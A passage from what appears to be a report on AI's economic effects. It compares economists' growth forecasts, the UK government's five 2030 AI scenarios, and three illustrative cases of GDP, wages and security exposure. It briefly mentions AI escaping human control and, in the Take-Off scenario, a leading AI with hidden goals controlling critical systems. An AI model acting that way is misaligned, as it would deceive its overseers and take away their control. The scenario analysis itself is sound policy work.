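| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI is more than 50 times as important as disagreement about its progress, but both are much smaller than the uncertainty each economist reports. The result for 2050 is similar.

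The 0.3 percent is small partly because these economists think rapid progress would add only about one point to growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 20 percent or more. Raising the chance from 6.7 to 20 percent therefore adds about 0.13 points to expected growth. If they thought rapid progress would bring the 15.4 percent growth of the extreme scenario, the same increase would add about 1.7 points.

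Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent, to allow for this year's advances, would also add only about 0.35 percentage points to their growth forecast of 2.5 percent. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress higher odds, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

Economists may disagree about AI's effects partly because they pictured different AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have pictured AI that just qualifies and another may have pictured far more capable AI. Each scenario also combines office work with robotics. The researchers think these differences matter little, because respondents' written explanations mostly described similar AI. Ruan's review of the research partly supports them, because it attributes the range of estimates to different assumptions about matters such as adoption, reorganisation and how well machines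 substitute for people. However, several of those assumptions depend on how capable the AI is.

### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK government combined the uncertainties by judgement. Its scenarios for 2030 use six "critical uncertainties": the capability of AI, who controls and has access to it, security, adoption, how far it replaces workers, and cooperation between countries. Each has a scale from 1 to 5, and even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's.

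| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Officials developed the method with more than 70 experts for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. That set was based on five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations whose outcomes didn't make sense together. A combination in which very weak AI replaces most workers, for example, would presumably be discarded. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. For the 2026 set, the officials made job displacement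 a separate uncertainty, rewrote all the scenarios and added Augmented Growth as a new theme.

Capability corresponds to the arrival date, and Take-Off is the only scenario with AI that meets this report's definition of AGI. Access and security together cover the spread of misuse, although the security score also includes AI that escapes human control. Cooperation is part of government policy. Adoption depends on both policy and firms, and job displacement is mostly a result of the other uncertainties. The officials give the hardware build-out no scale of its own and count it as a limit on capability, though they say a shortage of compute or energy could hold back adoption in many futures. They also leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can use the scenarios to test their policies.

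Capability alone doesn't determine output in these scenarios. The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score. In the first, people stay involved in most work, unemployment is stable, and the British economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. In the second, firms replace workers quickly and most of the profits go abroad. Unemployment reduces spending so much that it cancels almost all of the expected growth. Korinek and colleagues' model can't produce this result because lost jobs don't reduce demand in it.

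Even in the Take-Off scenario, where AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, growth only reaches the level of the post-war boom by 2030. The risks are much more extreme than the growth, because the leading AI has hidden goals and controls critical systems, and governments dismiss the warnings for fear of losing a race.

In their five scenarios, the officials generally assume that better AI leads to more adoption, but they point out that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if laws, culture or scarce compute limited its use. This combination is the 4.8 percent cell in the first table. The economists' forecasts suggest that many of them consider something like it the most likely result of rapid progress, so a government that tests its plans only against the five scenarios could miss an important case.

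### Three joint cases

The three cases below are the writer's illustrations, not forecasts. Their economic results come from Korinek and colleagues' model, adjusted for scarce chips or misuse. Output and wages are for 2030, compared with an economy without AI.

In the first case, AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and compute is scarce. This case starts from the extreme scenario with an elasticity of capital supply of 1, in which GDP is 21 percent higher and the average wage is 9 percent lower, but there are only enough chips for AI to do half as much work. Every effect in the model is approximately proportional to the share of work AI does, so both figures roughly halve.

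In the second case, AGI arrives at the same time as in the first, firms adopt it freely and dangerous abilities spread fast. The starting point is the main version of the extreme scenario, with GDP up 32 percent and the average wage up 10 percent. Attacks then reduce the use of AI by a quarter, and extra security takes 0.5 percent of output.

In the third case, AGI arrives in 2035 and compute is plentiful. AI in 2030 is as good as in the middle scenario, and companies can build as many machines as they want at the usual return.

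The measure of security is the average time a system stays exposed after a dangerous ability becomes public. Defenders need 12 months to adapt in the first two cases. The adaptation window is seven months in the first case, because few attackers have the hardware to run the best models, and two months in the second. The window is four months in the third case, but defenders have used the extra years to cut the time they need to six months.

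| | GDP | Average wage | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI, scarce compute | +10% | −5% | 1 month |
| Early AGI, free adoption, fast spread | +23% | +7% | 4 months |
| Late AGI, ample compute | +10% | +6% | 10 days |

The scenario with early AGI and scarce compute produces the same output in 2030 as the one with late AGI and ample compute. But wages fall in the first and rise in the second, because when compute is scarce, its owners collect most of the gain. A government couldn't tell the two apart from that year's GDP alone.

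The equality wouldn't last, because the economy that already had AGI would probably grow faster once enough chips arrived. If it grew by 8 percent a year after 2030 and the other by 4 percent, it would be 21 percent larger by 2035. Its wages could recover too, since the shortage that depressed them would be over.

Free adoption gives the highest output and the highest average wage, but some workers lose a lot. In the extreme scenario, before any allowance for misuse, the total pay of people in cognitive jobs is 31 percent lower than without AI, because there are fewer such jobs and they pay less. Free adoption also has the worst security. Its results would be much worse if the attacks were biological, because defenders might need years to respond and the loss would be a large number of lives rather than a quarter of AI use.

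The late case has good security only if defenders use the extra time well. If they still needed 12 months to prepare, the average exposure would be 2.7 months instead of 10 days, which is worse than in the early case with scarce compute.

The first two cases could also happen in sequence, since an early AGI would probably start with scarce compute. Free adoption on a large scale could come around 2030, and by then the same abilities might have reached many more people who would misuse them.
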